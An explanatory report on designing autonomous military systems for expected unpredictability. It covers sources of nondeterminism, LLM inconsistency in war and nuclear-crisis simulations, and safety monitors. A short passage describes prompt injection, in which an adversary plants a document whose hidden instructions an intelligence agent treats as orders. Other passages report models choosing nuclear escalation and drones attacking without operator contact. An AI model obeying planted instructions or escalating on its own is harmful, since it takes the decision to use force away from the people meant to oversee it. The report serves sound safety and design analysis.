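# Designing autonomous military systems for unpredictable behaviour that can be expected

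## What does it mean to expect behaviour that cannot be predicted?

An autonomous military system is a machine that, once a person has activated it, carries out a task by choosing its own actions within limits people have set. Examples can include a small drone that maps the inside of a building and a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Many such systems carry no weapon. Those that can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator are called autonomous weapon systems.

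Expected unpredictability is behaviour whose kind, and perhaps rate, people can foresee although they cannot foresee individual instances. Designers of autonomous military systems often cannot say what a given machine will do on a given day, since that depends on its software, the place and an enemy who is trying to disrupt it. They can still say in advance that some of its behaviour will go wrong or look strange, roughly in what ways, and sometimes how often. The nearest phrase in the literature is "known unknowns". Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), used it for failures of autonomous systems that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Taken literally, that is too strong, because calling a failure inevitable means anticipating something about it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could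 make costly mistakes on future battlefields* is more exact in saying that designers accept that there will be some error but do not know which error it will be.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and wrote that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's current AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

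### Autonomy with and without AI

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's definition. Its policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, states had no agreed international definition when the directive appeared, and many participants in the debate had been borrowing the American wording of 2012, which said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new wording drops "human" but still defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

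This definition depends mainly on what counts as "selecting" a target. If an operator picks out a particular formation of tanks and a missile then homes in on it, the Department of Defense counts the missile as semi-autonomous. Specifying only a model of tank does not count as selecting a target. A loitering munition, which circles over an area and dives at any radar or tank that fits a stored description, is therefore autonomous, even though people wrote the description. Giving an operator a switch to stop the weapon does not change its classification.

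NATO defines autonomy without reference to weapons, as a system's ability to function in line with desired goals, "within parameters established by programming and without outside intervention", using acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness (a running picture of its surroundings). In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human factors researcher Schraagen compares this with the American definition, which allows for an override, and reads "without outside intervention" as a real difference between the two. That reading may be too strict, since a machine can be able to work unaided while a person remains able to intervene. His other objection, that the NATO definition leaves open who sets the goals and what it would mean for a machine to have situational awareness, is harder to answer.

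Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, and a weapon can be autonomous without it. Phalanx and Goalkeeper are guns that defend warships against missiles at close range. Engineers developed them in the 1970s and, according to Schraagen, used no AI. Operators set limits on characteristics such as a target's speed and angle of approach, then activate the gun. It searches for, detects, tracks and fires at whatever matches the profile while people supervise. It will also destroy a friendly aircraft that matches. Schraagen observes that software for telling friend from foe would make the gun more intelligent but hardly more autonomous, whereas the ability to switch itself on would make it more autonomous and less predictable. UNIDIR (2023) similarly defines autonomy, which comes in degrees, as the latitude a system has in how it reaches its goals, and intelligence as its ability to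 work out the best course of action.

So the unpredictability of autonomous systems did not arrive with machine learning, and a design without AI is not automatically free of it.

### Determinism and predictability

A system is deterministic if its present state and input fix its next state. In *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, the Australian defence scientist Darryn Reid argues that such a system can be unpredictable even to someone who knows its rules, and that a non-deterministic system can be predictable.

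A textbook calculation supports his claim. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). The rule involves no randomness, but a small error in the starting value roughly doubles, on average, at each step. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so a person who knows the starting value to one part in a million cannot make a useful forecast beyond about twenty steps. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by three or four steps.

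If we record only whether each new value is above or below one half, the record has the statistics of a fair coin for almost every starting value. Nobody can predict the thousandth entry from a measured starting value, but about half the entries in a long record will be "above". Mathematicians call this type of process a Bernoulli system, and Reid lists such systems among the deterministic ones that are strongly unpredictable.

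Behaviour can be unpredictable in detail but predictable overall. Each toss of a real coin is random for all practical purposes, but the number of heads in 10,000 tosses will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Similarly, a patrol drone might pick its route at random inside a fenced area so that an enemy cannot learn its pattern. Its operator cannot say where it will be at noon, but if the controls reliably hold it inside the fence and bring it past every gate once an hour, the operator can predict everything about the patrol that matters.

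Testers use "non-determinism" more loosely than mathematicians do, to mean that a system produces different outputs on different runs from what the tester treats as the same input. Even a fully deterministic program can do this, because two camera images that look identical to a person may differ in a few pixels. Whatever the cause, a designer learns little from the mere fact that outputs vary. The designer also has to ask which features of the behaviour vary, by how much, and whether any of them affects safety or the mission.

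### A reliable drone in an unknown tunnel

Some uncertainty about a machine comes from its environment rather than its workings. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, an earlier UNIDIR report, Holland Michel (2020) distinguished technical unpredictability (uncertainty about what a system will do with a given input) from operational unpredictability (uncertainty about what it will do in the field because nobody knows what it will encounter there).

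The report gives the example of a fully autonomous drone that maps the inside of a tunnel network. Suppose the drone is exceptionally reliable and technically very predictable, so that its makers can say which way it will turn at any junction they are shown. The soldiers who launch it still cannot say in advance what it will do, because they do not know where the junctions are. This is true even if every turn it takes is correct. Holland Michel held that all autonomous systems have some operational unpredictability of this kind, even when they do not fail.

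The unpredictability of the drone's route is also much of the reason for building it. If anyone had known the layout of the tunnels, they could have programmed a route. Designers can reduce technical unpredictability with simpler software or more thorough tests, but even a flawless machine would be operationally unpredictable in a place nobody has seen. Learning more about the place, or limiting where the machine is used, reduces operational unpredictability. For example, a ship's gun that is safe enough on the open sea could be unsafe next to a civilian airport, even with the same code.

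In practice, unpredictable inputs and unpredictable responses often occur together. The drone may encounter something in the tunnel that its developers never exposed it to, such as a mirror or a curtain of falling water, and then nobody knows what the input will be or what the software will do with it.

### One release in 1,000

Suppose that one release of a certain munition in 1,000 goes astray, and that a force expects to release 5,000 over a campaign. Nobody can say which release will be the bad one. The chance that a single release goes well is 0.999. If the releases are independent of each other and the rate stays constant, the chance that all 5,000 go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, and the chance of at least one stray is

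1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3%. The chance already passes one half at the 693rd release. The expected number of strays is five, and the actual number will lie between one and ten about 98 times in 100. A designer with these figures cannot call the first stray a surprise, which bears on blame as well as on planning.

The designer in this example foresees the kind of event (a munition lands somewhere other than where the operator sent it) and its rate, but cannot foresee the instance, meaning the particular release, hour and place. The worst case cannot be worked out from the rate of 1 in 1,000, because it depends on how far a stray munition can fly, how large its warhead is and who may be underneath. People can know the kind, the rate or the worst case without knowing the others. For example, a drone with fuel for 40 kilometres and no tailwind will not hit a village 50 kilometres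 away, however often it strays. Similarly, the makers of a ship's gun knew that it could fire on a friendly aircraft before anyone could have estimated how often that would happen.

Both assumptions behind the 99.3% can fail. Independence fails when munitions share a source of error. Suppose the force releases its munitions in 100 salvos of 50, and each salvo shares one set of map data. Once in 1,000 salvos, the data are wrong and all 50 munitions go astray together. The rate per release is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of strays is still five. But the chance of any stray during the campaign falls to about 9.5%, and if it happens there are at least 50 of them. Someone who looked only at the average could not tell this force from one whose munitions fail independently.

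The assumption of a constant rate is the more fragile one in war. Suppose all the strays come from the one release in twenty that takes place under jamming (radio interference by the enemy), where the rate is 1 in 50. The average is again 1 in 1,000. An enemy who finds this out and jams every release raises the expected number of strays from five to 100. Reid makes the general point that more data yield more information about a process only under what he calls very restrictive conditions, one of which is that the process never changes. He is also troubled that almost every project to build an autonomous system relies on some assumption of this sort. His notes do not document this sweeping claim project by project, but his concern applies to any failure rate that a planner takes from a test range and uses for a battlefield.

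### Events nobody listed

People can foresee a kind of event, its rate or its worst case only if someone has already thought of the event. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Don’t Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* uses a lottery to explain the difference between situational and fundamental surprise, a distinction Zvi Lanir drew after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria caught Israel unprepared. Buying a ticket and losing is a normal event. Buying a ticket and winning is a situational surprise, because it is rare but known to be possible. The stray munition is a surprise of this kind. Winning without having bought a ticket is a fundamental surprise, and nobody can assign it a probability because no one's model includes it.

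Policy often groups reliability, robustness and resilience together, but they bear on unpredictable events to different degrees. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the White House memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security calls for reliable and robust systems. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time in stated conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when conditions vary. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions, or lose them safely and recover, when something unplanned happens. A drone that completes 999 of 1,000 flights in clear weather is reliable in those conditions. If it does nearly as well in rain and dust, it is robust to them. If it loses all navigation for a reason nobody foresaw, comes down in an empty field, and the unit can carry on without it, the drone and unit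 together have shown resilience.

The Naval Postgraduate School argues that designers should begin by asking "what plans, processes, and capabilities do we have in place" for situational and fundamental surprises, rather than by listing threats. It also says they should study historical cases of military surprise before making design decisions. This approach is attractive because a response such as landing, handing over to a person or ceasing fire can work even if nobody guessed the cause. However, the school wants systems that can handle any possible problem, and no engineer can build or test to that requirement. It supports its case with an argument and an analogy, but does not compare systems designed in the two ways. Designers will also need the list of threats, because it includes known problems such as jamming that they should plan for specifically.

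Reid takes the same idea further, arguing that good average performance is worth nothing if a system's owners cannot survive its first failure. He separates normal failure, which a force can tolerate and recover from, from decisive failure, which ends the operation. He wants planners to hedge against decisive failure before they look for gains elsewhere. He reserves the word "autonomous" for machines that can cope with states of the world nobody predicted, and by his count no deployable system meets this standard. The American definition is much broader and already covers a ship's gun from the 1970s.

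The Department of Defense has written some allowance for surprise into its rules. Its list of causes of failure ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", and it requires tests to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Before a weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in later operations. This last requirement implies that the department does not expect testing to find everything.

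### Predictable enough for whom?

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, her remarks for a panel at a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, Kate Conroy (2024) says that what counts as "predictable enough" is probably subjective and varies with the decision-maker, the organisation and its military objectives. The American directive lends her some support, since it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but gives no number. An officer whose ship is under missile attack might accept one unintended engagement in 1,000, while people who live under the flight path might be appalled by that rate.

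Given the conditions and a definition of "astray", the munition has a rate that tests can estimate, so her point does not make the rate itself subjective. Defining "astray", choosing the conditions and, above all, setting the threshold require judgement. A designer can at least state all three openly, so that others can dispute them.

More fundamentally, Conroy also doubts that a focus on predictability will do much to reduce awful outcomes, because people arguably planned and carried out some of the most shocking harms to civilians in current conflicts, with AI that "did exactly as asked". She names no case, and "arguably" is her own word, so her remark is not evidence of how common such harms are compared with those from malfunction. But her reasoning holds however common they are, because a weapon that hits what its operators choose 999 times in 1,000 will do so when they choose badly,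 and greater predictability would only make it better at carrying out that choice.

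## Where does the unpredictability come from?

In *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the US research organisation CNA, Ilachinski (2017) warned that the Pentagon underestimated the "fundamental unpredictability" of autonomous systems. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Its programmers did not know what rules it used to pick its moves. The unpredictability of autonomous systems has several causes, and engineers can remove some of them completely, although the word "fundamental" suggests a single property that nobody can change.

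*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests questions that help to separate the causes of unpredictability. They include whether the system responds the same way to a repeated input, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether its performance falls off gradually near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. A drone's software can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

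### Random choices that designers put in

Many route planners work partly by chance. The software scatters random points over a map, discards any that fall on obstacles, and connects the rest until it has a path from start to finish. Two runs on the same map usually give different routes. The random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, so a designer who fixes the seed gets the same route every time. Even when the seed changes, the designer knows that every route avoids the obstacles on the map, because the software checks for them.

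Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also use chance. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). When one token scores 1 point more than the only alternative, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and about 148 to 1 at a temperature of 0.2. At zero, the software takes the token with the top score. A staff officer who gives a model the same request for a plan twice at a temperature of 1 should expect two different plans.

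Randomness can help a system against an enemy who tries to predict its behaviour. Suppose a supply drone can fly one of two routes each day and the enemy has one ambush team. If the drone and the team are on the same route, the ambush destroys the drone 80% of the time on the open route and 40% of the time on the wooded one. If the drone always takes the wooded route, an enemy who notices will wait there and succeed on 40% of days. If the drone instead takes the open route with probability p, the enemy's success rate is 0.8p when the team waits on the open route and 0.4(1 − p) when it waits on the wooded one. At p = 1/3 both rates are about 27%, and the enemy cannot do better than that without knowing the drone's choice in advance.

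This protection depends on keeping the seed secret. If every drone uses the same fixed seed, an enemy who captures one can work out all future routes. A designer can fix the seed during tests, use a fresh secret one for each mission, and record it so that investigators can replay the flight.

### Arithmetic that depends on the order of addition

Language models often give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make them repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model was giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens,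 New York" and eight with "New York City".

The unpredictability begins with how computers add. They store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to score each token. When two tokens nearly tie, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

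The order of the additions changed because servers handle requests from many users in batches. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel processors, which finish at slightly different times, but Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical results. Its researchers rewrote the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) to add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched.

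The fix made the system slower. In a separate test on one chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have adopted the method. But *LLM-42* (2026) calls it a poor fit for busy servers, because a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. That figure may be out of date, since *Detent* (2026) claims "near-stock speed" in its subtitle.

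Fixed kernels alone are also not enough to make answers repeatable. The software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can change what the kernels receive (*Vosti*, 2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that answers can also vary with the number and version of the chips, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

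The Feynman experiment concerned text, not weapons, and its 80 different wordings were not necessarily mistakes. A drone that runs its own software on its own chip, one camera image at a time, may not have the batch problem, but it can still have a timing problem. *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, published in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case in which two allied unmanned systems run the same software, and each must wait for the result of a check before it recommends sharing a sensor track. One gets the result in time. The other has a busier processor, misses the deadline and does whatever its designers chose for that case. Real chips do slow down when they reach their heat or power limits. Designers cannot know which drone will miss a deadline on a given day, but they can list every step that has a deadline and decide what should happen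 if the result is late.

### How much do language models vary on military questions?

In an early study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise the US president in free-form text during a crisis with China over Taiwan. For each model, they ran 20 simulations of 20 answers at a temperature of 1. They scored the difference between all 190 pairs of answers within each simulation, from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). In a trial of this scoring method, swapping words for synonyms gave an average of 0.08 and changing the meaning of a text gave 0.37, so they took 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

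All five models varied by more than that, and the OpenAI models did so even at a temperature of 0.2. At a temperature of zero, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2 did for every model except GPT-4, which varied less. Two answers can partly agree and still have a high score. In one pair from GPT-4 that scored 0.73, both answers recommended talks through the United Nations. One also recommended withdrawing a destroyer for repairs, while the other asked for $200 million to speed up automated defences and let crews use non-lethal force.

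*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early experiment, in which five models played eight countries over a simulated 14 days. All the models tended to escalate suddenly, but their decisions followed no predictable pattern. Someone who knew this result could have expected escalation in a new game but could not have predicted when it would happen.

Newer models still give different answers to the same prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose between five options that ran from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. A model's five answers all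 agreed on only 43% of these prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer in all five runs on about 44% of prompts (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44), close to the observed 43%. But at least four of its five answers would agree on about 84% of prompts, and Jensen and colleagues found that level of agreement on only 67%. So the disagreement is probably concentrated in certain prompts, on which the answers are widely split.

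The researchers also shuffled the options on every run, which may account for some of the variation, and they had no human answers for comparison. Consistency did not imply restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

A change in the situation can also have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war. Someone who had tested the model only in open-ended games would have expected it to be a cautious adviser.

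Variation also builds up over long tasks, because each step starts from the result of the last. If a system has a 2% chance of leaving its usual path at each step, it has a 33% chance of leaving it within 20 steps. *ARIA* (2026), a small civilian test of an AI agent on car infotainment systems, fits this pattern. Tasks with one to three steps ended the same way in all five runs, while tasks with more than seven steps varied more, mostly because some runs failed to finish.

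Armed forces have begun to buy such agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. A designer could measure how widely the plans vary before anyone relies on one of them.

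### Small changes with large effects

Larwood and colleagues give a simple example of a system that overreacts to small changes. A light turns green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise. If the reading wobbles between 49.9% and 50.1%, the light flickers. A designer can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for each direction of change. For example, the light could turn green only above 55% and red only below 45%.

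Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values called weights. They contain many thresholds, and nobody has a full map of them. A simplified example is a camera on a loitering munition whose software takes the brightness of 100,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It reports a tank if the total is above zero. Random noise that shifts every pixel by 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.03. If an enemy shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 10. Real networks are more complicated, but attacks on them exploit a similar weakness, and Larwood and colleagues cite work suggesting that this weakness may be inevitable.

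A designer can find out which objects the software tends to confuse, such as tractors and self-propelled guns, and how often it does so on test images, but cannot list every image that would change its classification. Tracing what happens after the classification changes is more practical. An unstable classifier may do little harm if the munition must detect a tank in many successive images before it acts, but a second unstable component could make the problem worse.

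### Conditions missing from the training data

A network with fixed weights responds to a strange image the same way every time, but that is little help if nobody has seen the response before. Suppose developers train a drone to follow enemy vehicles, and in all their footage the vehicles drive on roads. The drone may have learned to follow roads instead. Nobody can tell from the footage which it has learned, and the mistake appears only when a truck turns into a field. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists it among the risks of autonomous weapons, and warns that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably in real conditions.

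Designers who know that their data has no footage of snow, or of cities at night, can expect trouble in those conditions even if they cannot say what form it will take. Gaps they have not noticed, like the missing fields, are more dangerous. A warning when the drone leaves familiar conditions would help, but Larwood and colleagues note that software may have difficulty detecting when that happens.

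### An enemy who chooses the inputs

An enemy, unlike bad weather, deliberately targets a drone's weak points. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej names camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways of distorting what an AI system observes. For example, an enemy might put a heated decoy under a net, send false navigation signals, or jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. Designers can list the drone's sensors and links and ask what it will do if each one fails or gives false information.

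Losing the link to its operator can also change how much a machine decides for itself. Areej mentions a June 2026 report that ten Ukrainian drones with no contact with their operators used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. The account comes from a Ukrainian drone developer.

An enemy can also trick systems that read text. Richard and colleagues explain that a language-model agent may treat instructions hidden in a document as orders. The enemy could leave such a document where an AI agent used for intelligence work is likely to retrieve it, and checking the file's format would not reveal the instructions. The designer can expect this kind of attack but cannot predict its wording.

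### Machines and people together

Emergent behaviour arises from interactions between parts and is hard to predict from the parts alone. Suppose two identical drones meet in a corridor too narrow for both. Each follows the rule "if another drone is in the way, back off, wait five seconds and try again". Both back off, wait and meet again until their batteries run down. Both drones follow the rule correctly, and no test of a single drone would reveal the problem. A little randomness makes the pair more reliable. If each drone instead waits a random whole number of seconds from one to ten, the chance of another clash is one in ten, and the chance of three in a row is one in 1,000.

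Daniel Trusilo makes a related argument about drone swarms in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*. He thinks individual drones can become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable at its task and harder to defend against. He gives no measurements. His argument is plausible for the task itself, but a swarm could reliably reach its target while one of its drones strays over a hospital. A designer concerned about that risk has to look at the individual drones as well.

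Groups of software agents can go wrong in a similar way. Richard and colleagues imagine three agents that separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but the plans assume different troop positions, and the conflict appears only when someone combines them. An error can also seem more reliable as one agent passes it on to another. Testing the whole group is also difficult. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent ways of coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

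Human operators add further variation. The research that Richard and colleagues review suggests that more automation improves routine performance but leaves operators worse at recovering when it fails. Larwood and colleagues use an imaginary example from air traffic control to point out that an operator who repeatedly gets advice too complicated to understand in time may start to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. Designers can work out how many decisions an hour one person will have to make, and can expect more unthinking approvals as that number rises, but they cannot predict which bad recommendation a tired officer will approve.

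### Learning that continues after deployment

Most AI systems stop learning before they enter service, but continual learning systems keep updating from new data in the field. A machine that passed its tests in March may therefore behave differently in June. Areej gives no example of a weapon that has done this in combat and says that the Ukrainian drones are not an example. But the risk is easy to see even in a very simple system.

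Suppose a radar learns the normal level of background noise. After each reading it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that reading, and it raises an alarm if a reading exceeds the current estimate by more than 5 units. An enemy who suddenly turns up a jammer by 10 units sets off the alarm, but one who turns it up by 0.4 units per reading never does, because the estimate lags the readings by at most 0.4/0.1 = 4 units. After 100 readings the noise is 40 units higher and no alarm has sounded. The update rule involves no randomness, and its designer could have found this weakness on paper, but could not have predicted what estimate a particular radar would hold after a month at sea.

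The behaviour of a system with frozen weights can also change if the system has a memory. Richard and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that tracks ships from one watch to the next and passes on its inferences along with its observations. The relieving officer cannot tell which are which. The agent's behaviour changes but its software version does not, so current procedures do not trigger a retest. Clearing the memory would return the agent to its tested state, but the next watch would then start without the record of ships that the agent was there to maintain.

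### What designers can remove, and at what cost

If a designer fixes the seeds and kernels, freezes the weights, clears the memory before each mission and allows enough time for every calculation, the drone will make the same decisions every time it receives the same recorded inputs. This helps investigators replay an accident. But no two missions have the same inputs. The sun moves, a gust pushes the drone a few centimetres to one side, and the enemy tries something new, so operational unpredictability remains and two flights over the same village can still end differently.

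Repeatability also means that every copy of the drone makes the same mistake in the same situation. Using software from several teams only partly protects against this. Eurasia Review describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

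The table sorts the causes by whether a designer can remove them.

| Cause | Can a designer remove it? | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws in planners and language models | Yes | Fix the seed, or always take the top-scoring option | An enemy may learn to predict the machine |
| Order of additions | Yes, on fixed hardware and software | Fix the kernels, and control scheduling and stored results | 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 for Thinking Machines Lab; a 56% loss of speed in one case for *LLM-42*; perhaps much less with *Detent* |
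| Late results | Can only limit it | Add computing power and choose a safe response to missed deadlines | More weight, heat and power use |
| Sharp responses to small changes | Can only limit it | Use hysteresis and require repeated sightings | Slower reactions |
| Conditions missing from training data | Can only limit it | Collect more data or narrow the permitted uses | Money, time and missions that the machine cannot fly |
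| Deception and jamming | Can only limit it | Combine different sensors and check sources | More equipment, and an enemy who adapts |
| Interaction among machines and people | Can only limit it | Use fewer machines, simpler links and fewer decisions per operator | Loss of speed and of the advantages of a swarm |
| Learning and memory after deployment | Yes | Freeze the weights and clear the memory | The machine cannot adapt or carry information forward |

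## How can a designer set limits on behaviour that cannot be predicted?

When designers cannot remove a cause of unpredictability, they can still limit what a machine can do when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a designer can stop a patrol drone at a boundary without knowing which route it will choose. But someone has to decide in advance where the boundary runs, how the drone will detect that it is close and what will turn it back. Engineers then need those decisions written as requirements that they can build to and test.

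### Turning expected behaviour into requirements

Engineers usually work out which limits a system needs through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways it could cause harm. Many traditional methods start with the failure of a part and trace its consequences. They can miss cases in which every part works as designed but the machine still does something unacceptable. *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems* (Camacho, 2026) calls these cases functional insufficiencies. The drone that learned to follow roads instead of vehicles is an example, since its camera, software and motors would all pass inspection. Camacho works for a software vendor, but his point does not depend on its products.

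Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the harm instead. Suppose an armed patrol drone has to stay inside a fenced area. The analysts first name a loss (the drone injures someone outside) and a hazard that could lead to it (the drone crosses the fence). They then draw a diagram of everything that controls the drone, take each command in turn, and ask how it could be unsafe. For the command "turn back", they would consider four possibilities:

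- The drone approaches the fence and no command comes.
- The command comes when turning back is dangerous, for example when a friendly helicopter is close behind.
- The command comes too late.
- The command ends too soon, while the drone is still heading outwards.

Next they look for causes, such as a false position signal or an overloaded processor, and write requirements that deal with them. One requirement might be that the drone must start braking early enough to stop inside the fence from any permitted speed. They can write this without predicting what the drone's neural network will do, because they only need to know that it might send the drone towards the fence.

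*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applied this method to a neural network that flies a wingman aircraft in formation with a leader. The limits on the planned flight test included flying only in daylight, using only two aircraft, and keeping a safety pilot ready to take over. For some tests of the collision avoidance and geofence (a boundary defined in software), the plan replaced the network with a scripted controller. This is sensible because testers can then trigger these safeguards deliberately instead of waiting for the network to make a mistake that triggers them.

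Analysts can start with the questions in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a CNA study that gathered concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. The study reduced 4,641 items to 565 questions by removing duplicates, concerns that autonomy did not create, concerns that were not legal or ethical, and anything that nobody could measure or act on. It sorted the questions into 13 "dimensions of autonomous decision-making": shared terminology, legal accountability, the degree of autonomy, the need for autonomy, command and control, protected people and objects, records of development, records of operations, human-machine teaming, testing, training, the length and area of a mission, and civil and natural rights.

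The questions are easy to turn into contract language. For example, "Can the system recognise a Red Cross?" becomes "The system shall recognise a Red Cross." Stumborg and colleagues describe these requirements as measurable and testable, but an engineer can't test this one without knowing at what distance, in what light, with how much mud on the emblem, and how many misses in 1,000 the buyer will tolerate.

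For each system, a programme manager discards any of the study's 565 questions that do not apply and divides the rest into "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, and "objective" ones, which are desirable if money allows. Any risk that remains passes to the commander who uses the system. The researchers chose not to rank the questions, because their importance depends on the operation and counting how often the documents mentioned each topic would be misleading. For example, only two of the documents mentioned the ability to recognise an act of surrender. The researchers checked their list by sending it to Defense Department specialists. This kind of review can reveal missing questions but cannot show that systems designed with the list are safer.

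### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Writing "the drone shall stay inside the fence" does not make a neural network obey. One way to enforce the rule is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, checked monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it before a limit is broken. In their tutorial, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an arrangement that works like this:

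1. The primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command such as "accelerate north".
2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be a moment later, and how fast it would be going, if it carried out the command.
3. A switching rule checks whether the drone could still avoid the fence from there. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the drone carries out the command of a backup controller, which might do nothing except brake.

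The cycle repeats many times a second. The primary controller can be a neural network, a language model or a person, because the monitor checks only the command and its physical consequences. This means engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again, as long as the drone's motors, brakes and sensors stay the same.

Engineers call this kind of switch between a complex controller and a simple one the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine and return to the old software if the new version malfunctioned. ASTM has since published a standard based on this design for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft.

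A switch can be abrupt, and a drone that flies along a fence may brake, return to its primary controller, head for the fence and brake again. Designers can prevent this with hysteresis, as with the flickering light, or by making the backup hold control until the drone has moved well away. They can also replace the switch with a filter that changes each command by the smallest amount that keeps the drone safe. One simple filter limits the drone's speed towards the fence to 0.2 metres per second for every metre of distance. The drone may then fly at 20 m/s when it is 100 m away and at 10 m/s when it is 50 m away, and its braking never exceeds 4 m/s². This is smoother than a switch, but the filter starts to slow the drone at 100 m, while full braking at the same 4 m/s² would stop it in 50 m.

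### What makes a state safe

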